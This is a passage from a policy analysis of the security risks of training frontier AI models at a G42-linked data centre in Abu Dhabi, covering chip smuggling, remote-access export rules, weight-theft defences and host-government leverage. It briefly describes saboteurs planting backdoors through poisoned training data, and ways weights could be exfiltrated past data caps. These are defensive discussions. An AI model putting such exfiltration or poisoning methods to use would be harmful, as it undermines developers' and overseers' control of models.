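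A developer can write stronger rights into its contract than Washington now has in regulation. It should ask for the results of the audit that Sheikh Tahnoon accepted in 2023, a full inventory of network and building-control equipment, and the employment history of everyone who could enter the server halls. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* also reports that Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks. Xiao promised American officials access to G42's data centres and employees. If G42 refused a developer similar access, that would be a reason to train its models elsewhere.

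### Landlord or operator

How much of this matters depends on what G42 does at the site. Its 2024 arrangement with Microsoft kept the roles of landlord and operator fairly separate. G42 and Khazna were building three more data centres, totalling 160 megawatts, for Microsoft to run its Azure cloud. The US government reportedly approved the first H100 licences for a facility that Microsoft operated.

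| G42's role | What its employees could reach | What the developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Builder and landlord | The building, power and cooling, and the cabling before handover | Origin of installed equipment, and an independent inspection before any chips arrive |
| Joint operator | Server halls and machines under repair | Staff backgrounds, escorts and entry records |
| Cloud provider renting out its own chips | The software that controls the machines, and possibly the weights | All of the above, plus who holds administrators' rights and who else uses the cluster |

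A landlord could still interfere. It could hide a device in the building during construction, and it knows where the cables run. But the developer can inspect the site before installing chips, bring its own network equipment and keep the landlord's employees out of the server halls. The developer has far less protection from a company that runs the software on the developer's machines.

G42's record is a good reason not to let it operate a cluster that trains a frontier model, but it isn't enough reason to reject every building G42 owns. A developer could accept G42 as a landlord if an American company owned and ran the machines, controlled access to the data halls and could inspect everything around them. The developer would have to get those terms into the lease before sending any chips.

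## Checking who else could use the chips: smuggling and remote access

Keeping G42's staff away from the machines protects a developer's weights, but China could benefit from an overseas cluster without stealing a model. Someone could smuggle the chips to a Chinese buyer, or a Chinese company could rent them and train its own model remotely. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, described both routes to Transformer, an AI news site, in late 2024. He added that a Gulf company could also train a model and send it to China. US export controls have restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 they mostly did not cover remote rental.

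### Known and suspected smuggling

The smuggling cases that have ended in convictions involve few chips compared with a frontier cluster. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in an investigation of a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, or less than 2% of what a gigawatt site holds. The total number of smuggled chips is unknown, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

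The suspected case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is far larger. On 23 November 2026 BIS put it and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List and said it would normally refuse licences to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say a diversion had occurred.

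US officials suspect that Megaspeed helped move Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At about $3 million for a rack of 72 chips, $12 billion would buy nearly 290,000 chips, which would draw most of a gigawatt of power. Megaspeed says that its business was lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

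Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the spying claims groundless. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, hours before BIS posted the listing. The affair gave Congress a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show where any chips went.

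Megaspeed is relevant because, like G42, it was a local cloud company that ordered American chips in bulk for use outside the United States. The two otherwise have little in common. G42 is large, closely watched and backed by a state, and it would lose much more if investigators caught it diverting chips.

### Why installed racks are hard to move

A smuggler can carry a few older chips in a suitcase, and an eight-chip server fits in a van. The Blackwell racks planned for Abu Dhabi weigh about 1.4 tonnes each and need liquid cooling. Thousands of cables join the 72 chips in each rack into what is effectively one large processor. A thief could pull out a tray of four chips, but the tray would be much less useful for training a large model without the rack's switches and cooling.

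A gigawatt site would hold about 4,900 such racks. Stealing 1% of them would mean trucking 49 racks, weighing nearly 70 tonnes in total, past the guards. The developer would also notice quickly, because the training software reports any chips that stop responding.

Chips are easier to divert before they are installed or after they fail than while they are in use. A front company can order complete racks for a data centre that does not exist and send them elsewhere from the port. Chips can also be diverted more slowly through repairs. If 1% of the chips at a gigawatt site needed replacing each year, about 3,500 would be removed, and some would still work or be repairable. A developer should therefore have its own staff or an American contractor record the serial number of every chip that arrives, and either destroy each removed chip or ship it back to the United States.

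### How location checks and inspections work

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. Given the speed of signals in fibre, a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can be at most 200 km away. China's nearest border is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip in China would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply to a server in Abu Dhabi. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip cannot be made to appear closer than it is.

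Someone who extracted a chip's key could defeat the check by responding from another machine. A chip that stops responding may have been stolen, broken or switched off, so an inspector has to go and look. The check also needs an outside connection to the cluster, which a developer guarding its weights would want to keep very narrow. The defence-bill package before Congress could make such checks compulsory.

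Inspectors can check a random sample of racks instead of opening every one. If 49 of 4,900 racks were missing, checking 100 random positions would give a 64% chance of finding at least one gap, and checking 300 would give a 96% chance. These odds depend on the inspectors choosing the positions themselves and matching serial numbers, because a rack filled with older chips could look correct from the aisle.

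Megaspeed's history shows that a single inspection may settle little. According to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, in June 2025. BIS blacklisted the company 17 months later.

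### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

US export controls apply when someone ships an item or hands it over. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) explains that since November 2023 a Chinese company has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even at its own data centre in Malaysia. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips and rented out time on them, a Chinese customer could send in data and download a trained model without receiving any chips. Older rules on weapons and military intelligence could still apply to some customers, but an ordinary commercial developer could generally rent as much computing as it could pay for.

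The House of Representatives treated this as a gap in the law and voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act to close it, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but the bill did not become law. BIS now also takes a tougher view of past rentals. Morrison Foerster describes the agency's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". A developer that plans to share a site with a company that has served Chinese customers should ask its lawyers how that history could affect future deliveries.

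Chinese companies also have a legal way to buy some chips. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, subject to a cap on volume, and has required checks against unauthorised remote access. Chinese companies renting chips in the Gulf would therefore mainly want Blackwell and later chips, the kind American developers are installing there.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

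Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The main terms are:

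- "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that share work as a unit.
- Indirect access counts, so putting a reseller in between does not avoid the requirement.
- If a data centre starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original purchase.
- Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
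- BIS decides each application on its merits and does not presume refusal.
- Recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about 130 times as many, so nobody could train a frontier model in a reasonable time with the computing power the rule leaves unrestricted at one site. A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from each of many unconnected data centres. That would be useful for serving models or running small experiments, but it would be a poor substitute for one large cluster.

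The exemption for recommendation systems is harder to police. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and the data-centre operator may not be able to tell which the customer is doing, particularly if the customer encrypts its work. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers. If Chinese founders had moved their company to Singapore or Abu Dhabi and it had no parent in China, the rule would apparently not cover it unless BIS decided that its real headquarters was still in China.

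### The rule's reach in the UAE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the data-centre control to sites "wherever located", so it covers the UAE. BIS has an extra licence requirement for the five countries it singled out for a high risk of diversion, but the UAE is not one of them.

Companies on the approved-entity list are not exempt either. BIS put the new control in part 744 of its regulations, and it had already said in July that the list does not override that part. G42 would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company, and so would Oracle or Microsoft.

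The new control largely resolves the complaint in Just Security that the limits on Chinese remote access had lapsed with the export licences. It is better than those limits in one respect, because it stays in force when BIS exempts a company from licensing. But BIS did not publish the old licence conditions, and they may have been stricter for small customers.

Enforcement is the weak point because a location check cannot detect rental, which leaves the chips where they should be. American officials would have to rely on the operator's customer records, intelligence, or the voluntary monitoring system that G42 has offered to build.

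BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from their countries, require new chip licences for them or downgrade their status under US export controls. The UAE, which gained its favourable status only in July, has a lot to lose. Within a day of the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's government said it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host or serve the seven companies, according to Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*.

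### How far the objection applies to one developer's training run

When one American developer uses an entire cluster for its own training run, no chips are left to rent to others. The developer also controls the software on every machine and would notice the missing capacity if an outsider ran work on them. Remote access is therefore a weak objection to the run itself, even if it is a strong objection to exporting chips to the Gulf in general.

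It applies much more to chips that G42 owns and sells time on. Under the reported 2025 quota, G42 would receive 100,000 of these chips a year. The 760-chip limit is less than 1% of one year's deliveries, so a prohibited customer could be a minor account.

Others could also use the chips while they sit idle between training runs. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100-equivalents from G42 and gives back 20,000 of them for two months. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak, those 20,000 could perform 4 × 10^25 operations. That is about a twelfth of what Grok 4 took, and enough to train a capable model. Few developers would leave so many chips idle, since they can use them for experiments or for serving customers. The risk is greatest when a project runs late or a developer runs short of money, and the chips' owner wants income from the idle ones.

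A developer that owns its chips can keep them or switch them off. One that rents should insist on a contract that bars anyone else from using the machines during the lease, even when they are idle, and lets the developer inspect the usage records. It should also wipe every machine before returning it, or the next customer might find parts of a checkpoint.

None of these terms protects the developer from what G42 does in its other buildings. If G42 rented chips elsewhere in the UAE to a Chinese company, BIS could remove G42 from the approved-entity list or downgrade the whole country. Deliveries to the developer's cluster might then stop, even if no Chinese customer had ever used it.

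## Checking whether the weights could be protected

A developer that owns its whole cluster can keep other users off the chips, but it still has to store the model's weights on site. A thief who copies them gets the result of the training run without paying for it. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer in late 2024 that developers should expect it to be "significantly harder" to secure weights abroad. The difference depends partly on how secure the weights are in the United States, and in 2026 even careful developers do not promise to stop a determined nation-state from stealing them there.

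### What a thief or saboteur would want

The weights are the main target because a thief can use them almost immediately. RAND (2024) points out that, beyond the weights, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which the thief might work out from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

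A training site usually holds more than one version of a model. Developers tend to wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so an early checkpoint may answer questions that the finished model would refuse. Some models are never released. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains "exploratory versions" it does not intend to release. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the theft of such internal models is the real danger to the United States, because they are more advanced than anything the public can use.

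The site also holds training data, code and some of the know-how behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats know-how as a separate problem because it is scattered across source code, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. A spy can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and RAND considers it harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep much of this know-how out of Abu Dhabi by leaving its researchers in California, but the training code has to be on the machines at the site.

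Brookings lists sabotage and covert manipulation alongside theft among the risks of foreign sites. A saboteur who altered the training data or code could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, and every product built on the model could inherit it. The developer can keep cryptographic fingerprints of its code and data at home and check that the files on site still match. This check would detect a changed file, but not a poisoned document that was already in the data when the developer took the fingerprints.

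### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 framework gives developers and governments a common scale for the security of model weights, with five levels (SL1 to SL5) defined by the attackers that each should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for it, including security staff from frontier developers and national security officials. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the top level. Thiergart, Tzfati and their colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that took advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

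| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through a narrow software interface |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
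| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection between the developer's secure network and any outside network (2026 draft) |

The step from SL4 to SL5 is large. The most capable states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, according to RAND. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues picture an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A state would mount one against very few targets, but the best American model could well be among them.

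RAND sorts 38 attack methods into nine classes. Five are mostly digital: running malicious code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, bypassing it (through a forgotten copy of the weights, for example), and exploiting weaknesses specific to AI. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways of reaching isolated data, getting into the building, compromising a supplier, and recruiting or coercing staff.

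The framework covers only the theft of weights. A site could score well on it and still be open to sabotage, so a developer should use it together with the SL5 draft, which deals with both.

### Where developers say they stand

A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers' current security levels are not public and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail SL2.

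Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a set of safeguards, called ASL-3, that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that these should protect the weights against most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminals and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, and they do not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic writes that defending against such attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far. By RAND's definitions, that puts Anthropic near SL3 overall, but below SL3 against insiders.

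Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry strengthen security to roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that dramatically speed up AI research. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company believes that a developer that accepted such burdens while its competitors did not might fall behind, and that this would be bad for safety.

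Thiergart and colleagues hope to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. If Anthropic is typical, a developer that starts a training run in Abu Dhabi before then could not reliably defend the weights against China there, but it could not do so in Texas either. The argument against the foreign site is that it gives an attacker more ways to reach the weights.

### What changes when the site is abroad

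Location makes little difference to ordinary hacking, because someone in China can attack a server in Texas over the internet as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. Of RAND's 38 attack methods, 20 are in its five mostly digital classes and 18 are in four classes where location can matter a great deal. A move abroad could therefore affect nearly half the methods, though this count doesn't measure risk, since an attacker needs only one that works. RAND's experts largely agreed about conventional hacking, but their answers about those four classes varied widely, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk a foreign location adds.

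Someone inside the building can do things that a remote hacker cannot. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Guards and locked doors work well against criminals but less well against the host country's own intelligence service, which may be able to send people in as electricians or recruit the guards. RAND warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have "a history of using the power of the state" for operations on their own soil. It does not name any countries, but the UAE arguably qualifies, since the system DarkMatter developed was later used against the government's opponents.

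Technicians also have to enter the halls constantly. Replacing even 1% of a gigawatt site's chips each year would mean about ten replacements a day. Thiergart and colleagues would allow unescorted entry only to people who had passed the strictest of five levels of vetting, and would require two such people to be present at all times. A developer could fly in Americans, at considerable cost. It could also vet local applicants, but most residents of the UAE are foreign nationals, so their records may be spread over several countries. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough for SL5 anywhere, and suggest that developers may need the government's help. The US government can investigate an American's background much more easily than a foreign technician's in Abu Dhabi.

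Builders have the best opportunity to hide something, because they are on site before the developer has anything to guard. In 1985 the United States halted work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices that Soviet builders had put in the structure. The SL5 draft calls for unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out. It also calls for conditioned power, so that nobody can infer from the machines' electricity use what they are doing. Developers can't add most of this at short notice. Khazna has already finished the first two buildings of Stargate UAE, so anyone planning to train there should find out now which of these features those buildings have.

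Supply-chain questions about the chips are much the same in every country because the chips come from the same factories. The questions differ for what the landlord buys locally, such as cabling, cooling equipment and cooling-control software. RAND's SL3 requires a developer to monitor the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

Engineers in California would control the run through undersea cables and an Emirati telecoms network. Encryption hides the content of this traffic. Thiergart and colleagues would use two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. They still list as an open question whether any long-distance link can resist the most capable states. A site in Texas would also need a link to California, but a foreign agency would find it harder to tap a cable on American soil.

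US counterintelligence is also weaker abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that stealing models would be "a lot easier" for China if developers trained them abroad, partly because the United States has less ability to investigate and prevent theft there. In Texas, the FBI can get a warrant, watch a suspect and make an arrest. In Abu Dhabi, it would depend on the Emirati authorities, who would not help if they were involved in the theft.

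Pilz's point has some limits. US spies face fewer legal restrictions abroad than at home, and the CIA seems to have learned a lot about G42 in 2023. But intelligence about a company's habits takes months to gather, and a thief with a fast connection could copy a model in an hour.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A cap on the speed of outgoing connections, like the one in the repealed diffusion rule, is a defence that works the same way in any country. If a model has 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes 2 bytes, the file is 4 terabytes.

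- Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, copying it takes 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes.
- Under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, it takes 40 days.

The limit need not disrupt normal work. At about 4 bytes per token, 100 gigabytes a day is enough for 25 billion tokens of text, far more than engineers need to follow a training run. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so the developer could still bring in training data at full speed.

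The developer might notice a theft that takes forty days, but a patient thief could still succeed. Under the diffusion rule's six-month test, the limit for this model would be about 22 gigabytes a day. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that a hacker who has taken over the software cannot lift it. Anthropic already limits outgoing data at the network level and says this makes large thefts slower and easier to detect.

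An outgoing limit leaves several gaps:

- A thief could compress the weights first. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would shrink to 1 terabyte and take 10 days, often with only a modest loss of quality.
- Four terabytes fits on a drive that a technician can carry in a pocket.
- A connection that the developer doesn't know about, perhaps one that a builder hid in the wall, has no limit on it.
- Training code and written know-how are small enough to leave in seconds.
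- The limit does nothing against a saboteur, who needs to get data in.

Someone would need access to the building to plant a hidden drive or connection, so this defence depends on how well the developer controls the site. The developer also has to bring its finished model home. The SL5 draft would have it use encrypted drives for anything too large for the limit, so the security plan would also have to cover the trip to Abu Dhabi airport.

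The draft also confines each store of weights to a single facility and forbids direct network links between stores. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be impossible under these rules. If the UAE replaced the later parts of its campus with a network of smaller sites, as it was reportedly considering, a developer might be unable to combine them for one training run while keeping the highest level of protection.

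### What encryption can hide from a landlord

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting them only inside a protected area of the hardware. Before the developer sends the decryption key, the hardware signs a message to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. Someone with administrator rights on the machine should then see only encrypted data.

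Confidential computing would be very useful in a building where G42 employees operated the machines, because they could do their work without being able to read the model. RAND includes it at SL4 where it is available.

Confidential computing does not yet provide the protection a foreign site would need. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor instead of controlling access to their memory themselves. Manufacturers of commercial systems also exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to stop. An attacker with a chip in a laboratory might therefore get past protections that would stop a dishonest administrator. Physical access is the main advantage that a landlord or host government has, so a developer in Abu Dhabi would most need protection from physical attacks, against which confidential computing is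 weakest.

Hardware security features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to press manufacturers for them while the chips are still being designed. For a run in 2027 or 2028, a developer would have to use chips Nvidia already sells or is about to sell, and compensate for their missing protections with guards, escorts and inspections.

### Where past thefts took place

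The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place in California. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the technology behind the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. A better-guarded data centre would not have stopped him because, according to prosecutors, he copied material into a notes application on a company laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

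RAND counts one or perhaps two leading models that leaked beyond recovery, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, Meta to researchers and Mistral to early customers.

In other incidents, people used a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They could do this for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. The company then contained the incident within 90 minutes.

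Chinese companies have also copied some of Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Distillation works through the same interface ordinary customers use, so it doesn't matter where the data centre is.

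None of these cases began with a break-in at a data centre, which gives some support to the view that location matters less than passwords and employees. But American developers have done most of their frontier training in the United States, so there have been few chances to steal weights from training sites abroad. The public record is also a poor guide to the most capable attackers. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

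### American landlords

Developers already keep weights in data centers that other companies own. Anthropic offers Claude through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, two of which also develop competing frontier models.

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, questioned this arrangement in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, arguing that corporate espionage teams at Amazon or Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to the companies' business. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three cloud companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

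Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company's ASL-3 protections also covered its cloud sites. The argument then turned to whether a cloud company's staff count as "insiders", since Anthropic promises less protection against insiders with access to the relevant systems. Habryka estimated that counting them would make 2,000 to 3,000 people insiders, where most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Another Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

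The dispute shows that a developer still has to trust its landlord when the site is in Virginia. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complains more broadly that the industry has mostly treated AI data centres like any others and set no separate cybersecurity requirements for them.

An American cloud company has strong reasons not to steal a customer's weights, because its executives would risk prison and its other customers might leave. An Emirati intelligence officer acting on orders would have no reason to fear an Emirati prosecutor, and G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser. The UAE would risk its supply of American chips if Washington found out, so the deterrent is political and depends on detection. A developer's security plan that counts the data center owner's staff as insiders, and excludes insider threats, doesn't address the main new threat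 in Abu Dhabi.

Poor security at home only partly justifies building abroad. As long as hackers can get in over the internet, spies have little need to bribe technicians, so location matters less. Once a developer has closed the easy digital routes, attackers will target staff and buildings instead, and the choice of country will matter more.

### If the developer would serve the model there anyway

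Serving a model abroad already puts a full copy of its weights there. If OpenAI served its best model from Abu Dhabi, a thief on the campus could steal the weights even if no training took place there. A developer that accepts this risk to serve customers in Asia cannot easily object to training there on the grounds that someone might steal the finished weights.

But training exposes more than serving does:

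| | Training abroad | Serving abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on site | Every checkpoint, including models the developer never releases | The models it chooses to serve there |
| Earliest possible theft | Before release | When the developer installs the finished model |
| Other secrets on site | Training code and data | Software that runs the model |
| Changes to software | Frequent | Few, if the developer fixes the software in advance |
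| Effect of tampering | Could reach every later copy of the model | Mostly limited to that site |
| Contact with the public | None needed | Constant, which allows distillation |

The difference in software greatly affects how well a developer could protect the site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 sites for serving finished models. Such a site would have one-way data links, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security and emergency work because these limits would be too awkward for general use.

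A training site is harder to lock down because engineers fix faults and change the code during a run. The SL5 draft would require them to test and sign every program before it could access the weights, and would ban interactive coding on machines with that access. These rules might be tolerable for a long run with stable code, but they would slow the experiments developers do between runs.

A developer can also decide which models to serve abroad. It could keep its newest model at home for six months and offer the previous one in Abu Dhabi, so that a thief would get a model that competitors may already have matched. If it trains its models there, the newest and least-tested one is on site from the start.

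In other ways, serving a model is riskier than training it. Serving usually puts copies of the weights in more buildings, and a thief needs to steal only the least secure copy. The copies also stay there for as long as customers use the model, while a training run lasts weeks or months. If a developer plans to send its newest model to ten foreign sites on release day, training at one of them exposes the weights a few months earlier, exposes the training code, and adds a risk of tampering. Training in Abu Dhabi would increase the risk much more for a developer that would otherwise keep its best models in the United States.

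The developer can test the site's security before putting real weights there. It could install a file of random numbers as large as the real model and hire an outside team to try to steal it, with some members working as the landlord's technicians. RAND recommends well-funded tests of this kind from SL3 upwards, including tests of insider threats. The team should also try to alter a training file without anyone noticing. If the team succeeds at either, the developer should not start a frontier run there until it has fixed the weakness and repeated the test.

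## What the host government could do to a running cluster

The host government can act openly, unlike a thief, who has to get into the site and copy the weights unnoticed. It makes the laws, controls the border and, in Abu Dhabi, is involved in most of the companies that a data centre depends on. Brookings adds that the host's leverage would be hard to undo because moving a large cluster is so expensive, and that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend the site.

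### Power, land and visas

The simplest way to stop a training run is to cut off its electricity. State-controlled companies run Abu Dhabi's grid, and a developer that installed its own gas turbines would still have to buy gas from the state oil company. The government could blame a cut on maintenance, or halve the supply so that the run takes about twice as long. A supply contract can promise compensation, but the money might arrive years later, and the developer would have to claim it from a company that the government controls.

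As landlord, G42 could lock the developer's staff out of the building, and planning officials could delay the permit for the next one. If Americans bought a majority of G42, the developer would have a friendlier landlord, but Abu Dhabi would still control the police, the planning officials and the grid.

A developer that keeps G42's employees out of the server halls has to bring in its own staff, who need Emirati visas. The government could stop issuing those visas for, say, 30 days. If 1% of the chips at a gigawatt site fail each year, about 290 would fail in that time. If each failure disabled a tray of four chips, the cluster would lose 0.3% of its capacity; if each disabled a whole rack of 72, it would lose 6%. The training run could survive either loss unless something larger broke, such as a cooling pump or a main network switch.

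Staff already in the country are more exposed. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying, which he denied. The president pardoned him five days later. A developer should make sure nobody on site holds a password or key that would be worth detaining them for.

The UAE has used a friendly country's site on its soil as leverage before. Canada supplied its troops in Afghanistan through Camp Mirage, a base near Dubai. In 2010, after Canada refused to grant Emirati airlines more landing rights, the UAE made the Canadians leave the base and announced that Canadian visitors would need visas. Canada had much less to offer the UAE than the United States does, so the case is a weak guide to how Abu Dhabi would treat an American cluster. But the dispute had nothing to do with the base, and a developer could similarly be caught up in an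 unrelated dispute.

### What a 30-day halt would cost

If a dispute stopped a $30 billion site for 30 days, the halt would waste about $0.5 billion, assuming the site loses its value evenly over five years ($6 billion a year, or $16.4 million a day). Buildings last longer than chips, but computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data centre's capital cost, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If $24 billion were equipment that lasted five years and the other $6 billion lasted 20, the halt would still waste about $0.42 billion.

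If the host government stopped a training run, engineers could restart it from the last checkpoint. The delay to the model would probably hurt more than the idle chips. Computing power for frontier training grows by about 14% a month, so competitors would be starting larger runs while this one was stopped.

Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A 30-day halt would last about 70% of six weeks. Unlike Anthropic's delay, which the company could time itself, a halt in Abu Dhabi would come when the host government chose.

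The developer might try to continue the run in the United States, but the limit on outgoing data that protects the weights from theft would slow the transfer. Copying a large model at 100 gigabytes a day could take longer than the halt, and a full checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone. Sending encrypted drives home every week would solve that problem. The developer would still need a free cluster of similar size in the United States, which it probably lacks, since it chose to train in Abu Dhabi.

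### Legal demands in the UAE and Britain

Close allies can also demand access to a company's machines. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets intelligence agencies get warrants to interfere with equipment and obtain information from it, which could include model weights. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British customers and challenged the order before a tribunal. The US government objected and announced in August that Britain had backed down, although the press later reported a narrower order.

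The UAE made a similar demand in 2010. Its telecoms regulator threatened to suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services, partly because their encrypted data went abroad, outside Emirati jurisdiction. Days before the deadline, the regulator said the services now complied, but neither side explained what had changed.

| | UAE | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of an intelligence demand | No independent approval is publicly known | A minister and an independent judicial commissioner |
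| Where a company can object | Emirati courts, or talks with the government | A specialist tribunal |
| Elected check on the government | A half-elected council that can only advise | Parliament |
| Taking private property | Allowed for the public benefit, with just compensation | Allowed in a national emergency, with or without compensation, if Parliament approves within seven days |

A developer would be better placed to challenge a seizure in Britain than in the UAE, even though the Emirati constitution gives property stronger written protection than British emergency law does. In Britain, the developer could sue the government with a fair chance of winning, and ministers would have to defend the seizure in Parliament. In the UAE, the president appoints the senior federal judges, and the national security adviser chairs the company that is the developer's landlord.

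A developer can move part of a dispute out of the Emirati courts. Britain has had an investment treaty with the UAE since the 1990s, while the United States had none as of 2025, so an American company that held its site through a British subsidiary might be able to challenge a seizure in international arbitration. As with Microsoft's London arbitration clause, an award would bring money but would not restart the training run.

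### The obsolescing bargain

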